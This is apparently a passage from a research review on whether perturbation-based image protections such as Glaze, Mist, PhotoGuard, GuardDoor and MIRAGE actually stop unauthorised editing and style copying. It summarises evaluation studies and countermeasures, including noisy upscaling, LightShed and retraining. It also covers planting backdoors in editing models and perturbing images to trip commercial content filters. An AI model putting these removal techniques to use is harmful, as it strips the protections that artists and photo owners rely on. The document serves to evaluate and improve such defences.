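Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025), in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, looked only at how well edits matched the text. They protected everyday photographs with PhotoGuard and edited them with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using five seeds. A language model rewrote each photo's caption into two instructions, one close to the original scene and one far from it. For a photo of a girl in a pink dress entering a wooden cabin, the close instruction described a boy in a blue shirt entering a brick house, and the far one described two cats on a couch. The team also tested style changes on photographs protected with PhotoGuard and paintings protected with Mist or Glaze.

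The match between each edit and the text was scored with CLIP-S, which is based on CLIP, and PAC-S++, a related score designed to agree better with human judgement. The table gives the share of cases in which the edit of the protected image matched the text at least as well as the edit of the unprotected image.

| Protection | Edit | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | Close to the original scene | 54% | 62% |
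| PhotoGuard | Far from the original scene | 62% | 68% |
| PhotoGuard | New style for a photograph | 78% | 68% |
| Mist | New style for a painting | 54% | 57% |
| Glaze | New style for a painting | 54% | 57% |

If a perturbation only changed the edits at random, the share would be about 50%. The figures for Mist and Glaze are barely above that, which suggests that these protections didn't harm the match rather than that they improved it. PhotoGuard's effect on style changes is much clearer.

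Tang and colleagues argue that the perturbation improves the match with the text by making the latents noisier at every denoising step. The model replaces noisy areas with new content guided by the text, so more noise gives the text more influence. To test this, they replaced the perturbation with weak random noise, and the match again improved on average. This result supports their explanation, which also fits SDEdit, where adding more noise makes the output follow the source less.

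It also points to the study's main weakness, which is that neither score measures whether anything from the source survives. A model that ignored the photo of the girl and drew two cats from scratch could score very well, but its user could have made that picture without the photo. The gains were larger for instructions far from the original scene, as one would expect if the model were relying less on the source. Tang and colleagues conclude that editing a protected image usually gives a desirable result, but their experiment had no check on the source content, which that conclusion needs, and no human raters, which would be preferable.

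Tang and Bharati measured similarity to the original instead and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about PhotoGuard. After style changes with InstructPix2Pix, unprotected photos scored 0.740 and PhotoGuard-protected photos scored 0.486, and they count the lower score as protection. The editing models differ, but a single picture could produce both results if it followed the instruction closely and looked much less like the original. Its usefulness to the unauthorised editor depends on what has been lost from the original, which neither score measures.

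### People judging copies of an artist's style

Hönig and colleagues avoided automatic scores because earlier work had found them unreliable for judging style. They tested Anti-DreamBooth, Glaze and Mist on work by five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures, with or without a countermeasure, and generated images for ten prompts, such as "a golden apple". Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared each result with an image from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work.

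Five people judged each pair, though the paper doesn't give the total number of raters. They answered one question about quality and another about style: "Overall, ignoring quality, which image better fits the style of the style samples?" The success rate is the share of votes for the image made from protected art. A rate of 50% means raters have no overall preference, and a rate near 0% means the protection works. Each figure below is based on 500 votes, with quality before the slash and style after it.

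| Countermeasure | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% / 22% | 22% / 31% | 9% / 19% |
| Random noise | 21% / 31% | 30% / 35% | 21% / 35% |
| DiffPure | 27% / 31% | 32% / 38% | 36% / 37% |
| An extended version of IMPRESS | 32% / 29% | 35% / 28% | 37% / 32% |
| Noisy upscaling | 45% / 44% | 39% / 42% | 43% / 44% |
| Best of the four for each image | 57% / 52% | 57% / 51% | 62% / 53% |

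Without a countermeasure, all three protections clearly made the copies worse, damaging quality more than style. Noisy upscaling removed most of that disadvantage but not all of it, since even its best result was 45%.

Hönig and colleagues conclude that the best methods produce images indistinguishable, on average, from those made with unprotected art. That conclusion rests on the bottom row, which is less convincing than it looks. Human votes decided which of the four images was best, and the same votes seem to have supplied the score. If so, lucky votes would push the score up, and four equally good methods would score well above 50%. The comparison image also came from a single attempt. A forger can try four methods and keep the best picture, so the row describes a realistic advantage, but it doesn't show that the protection has no remaining effect.

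The results varied widely between artists. Against Glaze, noisy upscaling scored 12% for quality with one contemporary artist and 54% with another. It did worst where the model copied the style badly even from unprotected art. In a separate check, raters judged at least 70% of the copies made from unprotected art successful, so the copies used for comparison were usually reasonable imitations.

In a pilot by Hönig and colleagues, responses were barely better than random. The researchers then added a training session and preliminary questions, and accepted only people who answered at least 80% of the control questions correctly. Most artists they approached were reluctant to take part. Artists might notice differences that other people miss, but the researchers reasonably argue that the buyers of an imitation may not be artists either.

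The wording of the question also matters. Glaze's developers asked raters whether an imitation succeeded, without giving them a competing image for comparison. Hönig and colleagues convert Glaze's published results to the scale used in their own study and get a success rate of at most 10%, far below the 22% and 31% they found with no countermeasure. They attribute the gap to small differences in fine-tuning, and show with one artist's work that such differences can weaken Glaze considerably.

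### Two small studies with pictures of cats

Pleimling and colleagues ran two rater studies on Mist. They used textual inversion to teach a model the concept "cat" from groups of five pictures, then asked people to compare images it generated. Each participant judged 20 pairs plus three control pairs, and a majority of three people decided each pair. Six questions covered noise, distortions, detail, fit with the word "cat", fit with the prompt and overall realism.

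In the first study, 15 participants compared 100 pairs of images. One image in each pair came from unprotected pictures, and the other came from protected pictures that were either left untreated or treated with noisy upscaling, LightShed, FLUX.1 or GPT-4o, with 20 pairs for each of the five conditions. Raters judged more than 80% of the GPT-4o images to be better depictions of cats than the images from unprotected pictures. In the second study, six participants compared GPT-4o with LightShed or noisy upscaling in 40 pairs, and preferred GPT-4o in 87% to 100% of them, depending on the question.

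Samples this small can reveal large differences. If raters prefer one method in all 20 pairs, the true preference rate is probably above 83%. But 20 pairs can't show that two methods are equally good, because a 10 to 10 split is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Finding no significant difference between FLUX.1 and unprotected pictures therefore doesn't establish that FLUX.1 fully removed the protection. The raters were also few and each judged many pairs, so unusual tastes could have affected the results more than the number of pairs suggests.

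Raters saw more noise in the images from untreated Mist-protected pictures than in those from unprotected ones, but they did not significantly prefer the unprotected versions as pictures of a cat. Mist had evidently not hidden the concept very well, so a countermeasure had little to restore. Removing a perturbation also can't explain why GPT-4o's results did better than unprotected pictures, which had no perturbation. GPT-4o probably improved the pictures in general.

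The two teams' findings on noisy upscaling differ somewhat. In Hönig and colleagues' study, its results came close to those from unprotected art, but Pleimling and colleagues' raters found its images clearly worse in detail and realism. The later Pleimling study used a newer version of Mist, smaller images and a different training method, any of which could explain the difference.

### From copying a style to editing a photograph

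These human ratings are good evidence that treating a picture can remove much of a perturbation's effect, which matters for direct editing too. They don't show whether the treated picture is still good enough to edit. Someone copying a style needs new images that look like the artist's work, so a misplaced brushstroke doesn't matter. In the cat studies, any convincing cat would do. An edit of a photo of a particular woman also has to keep her face, which neither kind of rating tests.

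Hönig and colleagues tested noisy upscaling on unprotected art. Raters preferred the treated version 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% for style, which suggests it does little visible harm. But the raters judged only two artworks by each of six artists, and the researchers didn't ask them whether a face still belonged to the same person.

Fine-tuning can also spread a perturbation's marks to everything the model later generates, whereas in direct editing the perturbation has to disrupt a single edit. A success rate of 43% against Mist after noisy upscaling therefore can't be converted into an edit success rate. It could overstate or understate that rate, depending on how much detail the edit needs and how the editing model responds to what remains of the perturbation.

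### People and machines judging the same edits

Grebe and colleagues had ten student assistants rate 9,000 direct edits made by FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit. One assistant rated each output, without knowing which protection or editor had been used. The assistants saw the source image, the instruction and the edit, and applied the same criteria as the machine judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers used their own editing tasks and two existing collections, including EditBench, whose tasks change the background, style or weather.

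Some of the differences were large. In the table, "within the scene" means edits that alter the existing picture rather than place its subject in a new one. Figures in brackets are for unprotected images. EditShield protects an image by pushing its latent representation away from that of the original.

| Protection and task | ESR, machine | ESR, people | Relative ESR, machine | Relative ESR, people |
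|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, FIBO-Edit, EditBench | 50.0% (70.7%) | 73.3% (79.7%) | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| EditShield, FIBO-Edit, within the scene | 10.7% (67.3%) | 38.0% (86.0%) | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| DeContext, FLUX.2, within the scene | 20.7% (78.7%) | 38.0% (89.3%) | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| PhotoGuard, FLUX.2, within the scene | 18.0% (78.7%) | 11.3% (89.3%) | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| VETO, FLUX.2, within the scene | 0.7% (78.7%) | 0.7% (89.3%) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

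PhotoGuard stopped 29% of the EditBench edits that FIBO-Edit would otherwise have completed according to automatic scoring, but 8% according to human raters. On FIBO-Edit, the raters accepted more edits than automatic scoring did for every protection. On FLUX.2 they were sometimes stricter, as with PhotoGuard, so no single correction would convert automatic scores into human ones.

The automatic scorer also received written descriptions of the original scene and the intended result, which the human raters did not see, so it may have rejected edits for omitting a detail whose absence people didn't notice. For a fake photograph, the human ratings seem more relevant, but even they may be too strict. The raters were looking for flaws with the source image beside them, while someone who sees the fake online usually has neither the source nor a reason to check.

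To measure agreement on individual edits, Grebe and colleagues had five people rate the same 300 outputs. Two people agreed 82.1% of the time on average, and Gemini agreed with the majority 87.0% of the time. The higher figure doesn't show that Gemini is more reliable than a person, because a majority of five is a steadier standard than one other rater. Because most of the edits failed, Gemini and the majority would have agreed on about two thirds of the outputs by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.60. Qwen3-VL, an open model, agreed with the majority on 71.9% of the outputs it could be scored on, with a kappa of 0.37.

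Human raters agreed most when the result was obvious. Pairs of raters agreed on 97.3% of FLUX.2's edits of VETO-protected images, nearly all of which failed, but on only 63.3% of FIBO-Edit's edits of unprotected images. The machine judge is therefore most reliable for protections that stop almost all edits, and it usually ranks the methods in the same order as people do. It is less reliable for success rates in the middle of the range, such as those for hardened protections like VETO with EOT at ε = 8, which let through about half of the usual edits after JPEG compression. People didn't rate those edits, so the true share could be noticeably different.

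The five raters also recorded why edits failed. For VETO, they identified a problem other than visual flaws, such as a missing edit or a changed identity, in 95.3% of ratings on FLUX.2 and 84.0% on FIBO-Edit. Cleaning up the finished picture would therefore rarely fix these edits.

### What a meaningful test needs

A test of protection should establish whether the unauthorised editor gets a usable picture. Raters should judge each edit against both its instruction and the source image. They should judge edits of unprotected images the same way, with the same countermeasures applied. Several people should rate at least the doubtful cases. For portraits, they should also say whether they recognise the person.

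Instructions for such tests also shouldn't describe details that the model is meant to take from the source photo. Grebe and colleagues found a task in an existing collection that mentioned a "tiramisu cake". An editing model could draw a tiramisu from those words alone, so finding one in the output doesn't show that the model used the photo.

In *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026), participants ranked protections by how well they disrupted the intended edit. These rankings don't show how often each protection succeeded, so the best of five could still let most edits through.

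Raters would also have to judge the edits from every seed and countermeasure tried, since an image is safe only if every edit fails. Hönig and colleagues' best-of-four comparison comes close to this for style, although one group of raters should choose the best image and another should score it. For direct editing, Grebe and colleagues had people rate one attempt per task on images that had not been compressed, cropped or purified, so the ratings measure how well the protections work when nobody tries to get around them.

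## Evidence from public tools and commercial services

Almost all the evidence so far comes from controlled experiments in which researchers protected pictures and then tried to edit or copy them. Artists have downloaded protection tools millions of times, but download counts don't measure how often someone tried to misuse a protected picture and failed.

Zhang and colleagues come to a similar view in their survey of August 2026. They find that researchers still test most protections mainly against opponents who don't adapt or adapt only weakly, and that evidence from outside controlled benchmarks is scarce. The survey also covers face recognition, CAPTCHAs and watermarks, so the finding isn't specific to editing. It sorts evidence of robustness into three grades, according to what a protection has survived:

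- Static validation, where the image goes unaltered into one fixed pipeline.
- Routine media operations, where someone compresses, resizes or re-encodes the image without knowing about the protection.
- Informed adaptive countermeasures, where someone who does know about it purifies the image, retrains a model or removes the signal.

A protection's measured effectiveness can change sharply from one grade to the next. VETO at ε = 4, for example, stopped nearly every edit of untouched images but almost none once the images had been JPEG-compressed. The grades also don't cleanly separate routine from informed treatment, because someone who knows about the protection may choose ordinary compression and adjust its strength.

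A separate scale describes how realistic a test was, from laboratory demonstrations, through tests on systems the researchers don't control, to sustained operational use. Glaze has been in public use since 2023, though it guards against a misuse other than direct editing.

### Glaze and its updates

A team at the University of Chicago released Glaze in March 2023 and added a free web version that August for artists without powerful computers. Glaze changes a picture so that AI models process it as a different style. For example, they might process a realistic charcoal portrait as an abstract painting. The tool is meant to stop people from copying an artist's style by fine-tuning a model on the artist's work. The Glaze team warns that it does little or nothing for styles a model has already learned, such as impressionism, and that it is not a permanent solution.

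The team also writes that screenshots, cropping, resizing, compression and added noise don't break Glaze. This claim is too strong, because compression alone undid about half of Glaze's effect on style copying in Cao and colleagues' experiment.

Attempts to bypass Glaze began early. Spawning, an organisation that helps artists opt out of AI training, reported in *We tested Glaze art cloaking* that it seemed to have succeeded and was sharing its findings with the developers. The purifier IMPRESS followed in late 2023. The Glaze team lists it as a known attack but has concerns about its methodology.

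Glaze's developers said version 2.0 was much more robust, especially for smooth styles such as cartoons. Hönig and colleagues tested it at its strongest setting on the work of one cartoon artist. The perturbation was more visible than in the earlier version, but noisy upscaling still allowed almost perfect copying of the style. One artist is a small sample, but this was a style the update was expected to protect well.

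The Glaze team released version 2.1 in June 2024, with changes meant to resist noisy upscaling. In their reply to Hönig and colleagues, they confirmed that noisy upscaling removed much of version 1's protection and had some effect on version 2.0. They objected that it replaces many of the artist's pixels with ones generated by a model, so removing more of Glaze also removes more of the artist's style. They saw the most damage in faces, textured art and high-contrast pictures.

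That objection is plausible, and damage to faces would matter even more to someone editing a portrait. But the team ran its first tests with its own version of the upscaler and later acknowledged that the original code produced better pictures.

It is unclear how much version 2.1 helped. The Glaze team showed sample pictures and said results varied considerably between artists. By September 2024, *GLEAN* (2024) had reported promising results from a removal method trained on images from version 2.1. The team had said it was planning a stronger update, but the project's home page, Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, describes version 2.2 only as adding support for newer graphics cards.

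### Pictures that an update can't reach

The Glaze team and its critics also disagree about whether to offer a protection that somebody will eventually break. The team compares Glaze to anti-virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though they aren't future-proof, and expects artists to protect their pictures again when a new version comes out.

The comparison with spam filters is imperfect because updating a filter changes how it treats every later message, while updating Glaze doesn't change picture files that are already protected. An artist can protect the originals again and replace the pictures on their own website, which helps against people who first download them after that, but copies that others have already saved keep the old perturbation. Fawkes, a tool that protects photos against face recognition, had the same problem.

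Replacing most of the old pictures may not be enough either. Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 18 pictures, so somebody who had saved 18 old ones could train on those and ignore the rest. Editing a picture directly requires only one old copy of it.

Updates to protection tools still protect new work, which may matter most to an artist who keeps producing. The owner of a family photograph gains much less, because the photograph has no newer version.

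### Learning the pattern from the tool itself

Anyone who can run a protection tool can use it on their own pictures, which gives them pairs of images that differ only in the perturbation. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used such examples to train a network that recognises protected images and extracts the perturbation, which the software can then subtract. They tested it on several tools, including Glaze and NightShade, which comes from the developers of Glaze and corrupts a model's training by teaching it false associations. According to the University of Cambridge, people have downloaded Glaze and NightShade almost nine million times.

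LightShed identified 99.98% of NightShade images and flagged no unprotected ones. These figures measure detection, which is easier than restoring the picture. Foerster and colleagues also report that LightShed removed the perturbations effectively, and that one trained model can recognise several kinds of protection. Detection alone could help an unauthorised editor tell whether an edit failed because of a perturbation or a difficult request.

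The Glaze team keeps its code closed to make tailored attacks harder. That doesn't prevent the LightShed attack, which needs only the tool's output. The LightShed team shares its code only on request and for research, but others could build something similar from the published description.

In 2026, Pleimling and colleagues tested the version of LightShed that its developers had trained for Mist and found that it failed to restore Mist-protected pictures to clean quality. In their study with pictures of cats, raters preferred images generated from unprotected pictures to images generated from LightShed's output in more than 85% of pairs, both for image quality and for how well the image depicted a cat.

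Some of that damage may have come from LightShed rather than the perturbation, since Mist alone had not significantly worsened the depiction of a cat.

Pleimling and colleagues also fine-tuned a general image model, Stable Diffusion XL, on pairs of protected and unprotected faces. This raised its success rate against UnGANable, the protection against face-altering GANs, from 64% to 70%. Stable Diffusion 3 reached 78% without any pairs, so in this test a better general model helped more than access to the protection tool.

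### Trials on commercial editors

Zhao and colleagues tested protected images on three commercial services, Seedream, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro. All three edited the images successfully, as did the two open models in the same trial, but the evidence is a handful of examples without success rates.

In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. They protected 148 pictures with both forms of PhotoGuard, with BlurGuard and with TDAE, a method meant to transfer between models. The surrogate was Klein-4B, the small FLUX.2 model. The protections degraded edits on Klein-4B but very rarely stopped the commercial services. Even those few successes may overstate the protection, because the judge counted any incorrect edit as a success, and commercial editors sometimes misread instructions even when a picture is unprotected.

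The test doesn't cover VETO, which appeared a month later, but there is little reason to expect a perturbation fitted to FLUX.2 to work on unrelated models. A protector also can't easily fit a perturbation to a commercial service. Without the model's weights, they would have to send the service thousands of slightly different images, which Nasery and colleagues estimate would cost more than $50 per picture.

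Evidence about real social media uploads is weaker still. Grebe and colleagues imitated an upload by compressing and resizing the image, and Nasery and colleagues imitated the square preview that some sites create. Real sites may process pictures more or less heavily, and can change their processing at any time. A simple, direct test would be to post protected and unprotected copies on several sites, download them again and edit both.

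### Asking the developer to help

Salman and colleagues anticipated much of this in 2023, writing that no perturbation would transfer perfectly to future models. They proposed that each company developing these models offer a service that protects people's images against its own model. When training a new model, the company would plant the existing perturbations as backdoors, hidden patterns that a model learns to respond to in a particular way. They suggested that governments might have to compel companies to take part.

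With this approach, the developer would adapt the new model to pictures already online, so a new release could preserve or even strengthen an old protection. An unauthorised editor could still use a model from a developer that had not taken part.

Zeng, Cao and Lin (2025), in *GuardDoor*, built a version of this for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The owner sends a picture to the provider, who passes it through an image encoder and decoder. The result looks almost the same but carries faint traces of the process, which serve as the trigger. The provider also retrains the editing model's encoder E to minimise

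‖D(E(x)) − x‖ + α · ‖E(h(x)) − E(x_black)‖

where D is the decoder, h(x) is the marked picture, x_black is a black image and α sets the balance. The first part keeps the model working on ordinary pictures. The second makes it treat marked pictures as black.

The table gives the PSNR between edits of protected and unprotected images, so a lower figure favours the protector.

| Treatment before editing | PhotoGuard | EditShield | GuardDoor |
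|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 18.3 | 10.2 |
| JPEG | 20.7 | 20.6 | 13.5 |
| Upscaling | 20.2 | 19.2 | 11.7 |
| DiffPure | 20.9 | 20.3 | 12.0 |
| IMPRESS | 21.0 | 18.9 | 15.5 |

GuardDoor still protected pictures much better than the other methods after every treatment. Marking a picture took 0.03 seconds. It did worst on a set of faces from outside its training data, where GPT-4o rated the protection 6.3 out of 10 after IMPRESS, compared with 9.9 for untreated pictures.

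The purifiers tested may have been unusually easy for GuardDoor to withstand. Zeng and colleagues ran DiffPure and the upscaling with latent diffusion models, which also pass the picture through an encoder and decoder. That could leave traces similar to the trigger, so a purifier that works directly on pixels would be a harder test. Pictures generated by Stable Diffusion come out of such a decoder too, so the model might black out images that users had generated themselves. The photographs and paintings that Zeng and colleagues tested don't have this problem.

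An unauthorised editor can avoid GuardDoor by using another company's model or the original Stable Diffusion 2.1, which lacks the backdoor. VisiLock, a method that Grebe and colleagues cite, concerns authorising edits made from written instructions. If the editing model enforces the authorisation, people can avoid VisiLock too by using a model without that check.

### When users can change the model

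Providers that let people download a model face a further difficulty, because those people can retrain it. *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, a workshop paper from October 2026, sets out four requirements for protection built into such a model. The protection should block edits of protected images, leave edits of other images unaffected, work with protection tools that people already use, and survive attempts to remove it by retraining.

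The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 to turn pictures protected by a faint version of Mist (ε = 2) into high-contrast patterns. In principle, a model like this could strengthen the protection of pictures already online, which no update to Mist itself could do. But they tested only Mist, so it is unknown whether one model could support several tools.

The researchers measured protection by the LPIPS distance between edits of protected and clean pictures, where a higher distance means stronger protection. The distance was 0.225 on the ordinary model and 0.751 on the retrained one. They then tried to undo the protection by training the encoder to reconstruct protected pictures normally. One pass through 73 paintings was enough to reduce the distance to below 0.225. Unlike purification, this training is needed only once, and the model can then edit any number of protected pictures.

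A version hardened by training against simulated removal attempts lasted longer. Its distance was 0.743 at first and still 0.622 after 20 passes, although a second run ended at 0.495. However, it reproduced unprotected pictures less accurately, which would affect everyone who used the model. The typical error, compared with the original model's output, rose from about 7 levels out of 255 to about 13.

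Nobody tried a removal method tailored to the hardened model, so even this result may be optimistic. The researchers call it "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security". They also assume that unprotected weights are unavailable, but Stable Diffusion 2.1 was already public without the protection, so someone could use the original instead. The approach makes more sense for a new model released only with the protection.

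### Setting off a service's own filter

Commercial services already check uploaded pictures for prohibited content and refuse to edit those that fail. MIRAGE, a method proposed by Nasery and colleagues, perturbs a harmless picture so that the filter misclassifies it as prohibited, and the service then refuses to edit it, whatever the instruction.

The filters are secret, so the protector uses public models that summarise an image's content as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The search maximises

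Σ_i φ_i(x + δ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where φ_i is the average similarity, according to model i, between the protected picture and a small set of sexually explicit images and phrases. The main version uses eight such models, along with other public image encoders and moderation models, and includes random crops, blur and compression in the search.

At ε = 16, each of the three services refused at least 88% of the protected pictures. Transfer was probably easier here because the perturbation only has to push a filter past its threshold, rather than disrupt an unknown editing model, and because providers set their filters cautiously to avoid legal trouble.

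Nasery and colleagues tested countermeasures on 48 photographs of people. Compression and downsizing made no difference, but a simulated social media crop lowered GPT-Image's refusals to 72%, and rebuilding the picture with a local model lowered them to 56%. A countermeasure that used similar public models to push the picture away from the prohibited content cut refusals by Gemini and Grok to 12.5% (6 of 48). It also damaged the pictures, and an automatic judge classified the edits as showing a different person.

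An unauthorised editor can avoid the filter by using a local model, and will know to switch to one if the filter refuses the picture. Nasery and colleagues report promising early results from combining MIRAGE with a PhotoGuard-style perturbation, but the protector would have to know which local model the editor would use.

If editing services mistake a holiday photo protected with MIRAGE for explicit content, a social media site's filters might do the same and block the owner's post. MIRAGE works without providers' cooperation, but they can defeat it by retraining their filters to ignore such perturbations. Its effectiveness can also change without a deliberate response. MIRAGE's success rate against Grok fluctuated significantly between early and mid-June 2026, which Nasery and colleagues suspect was due to unannounced updates.
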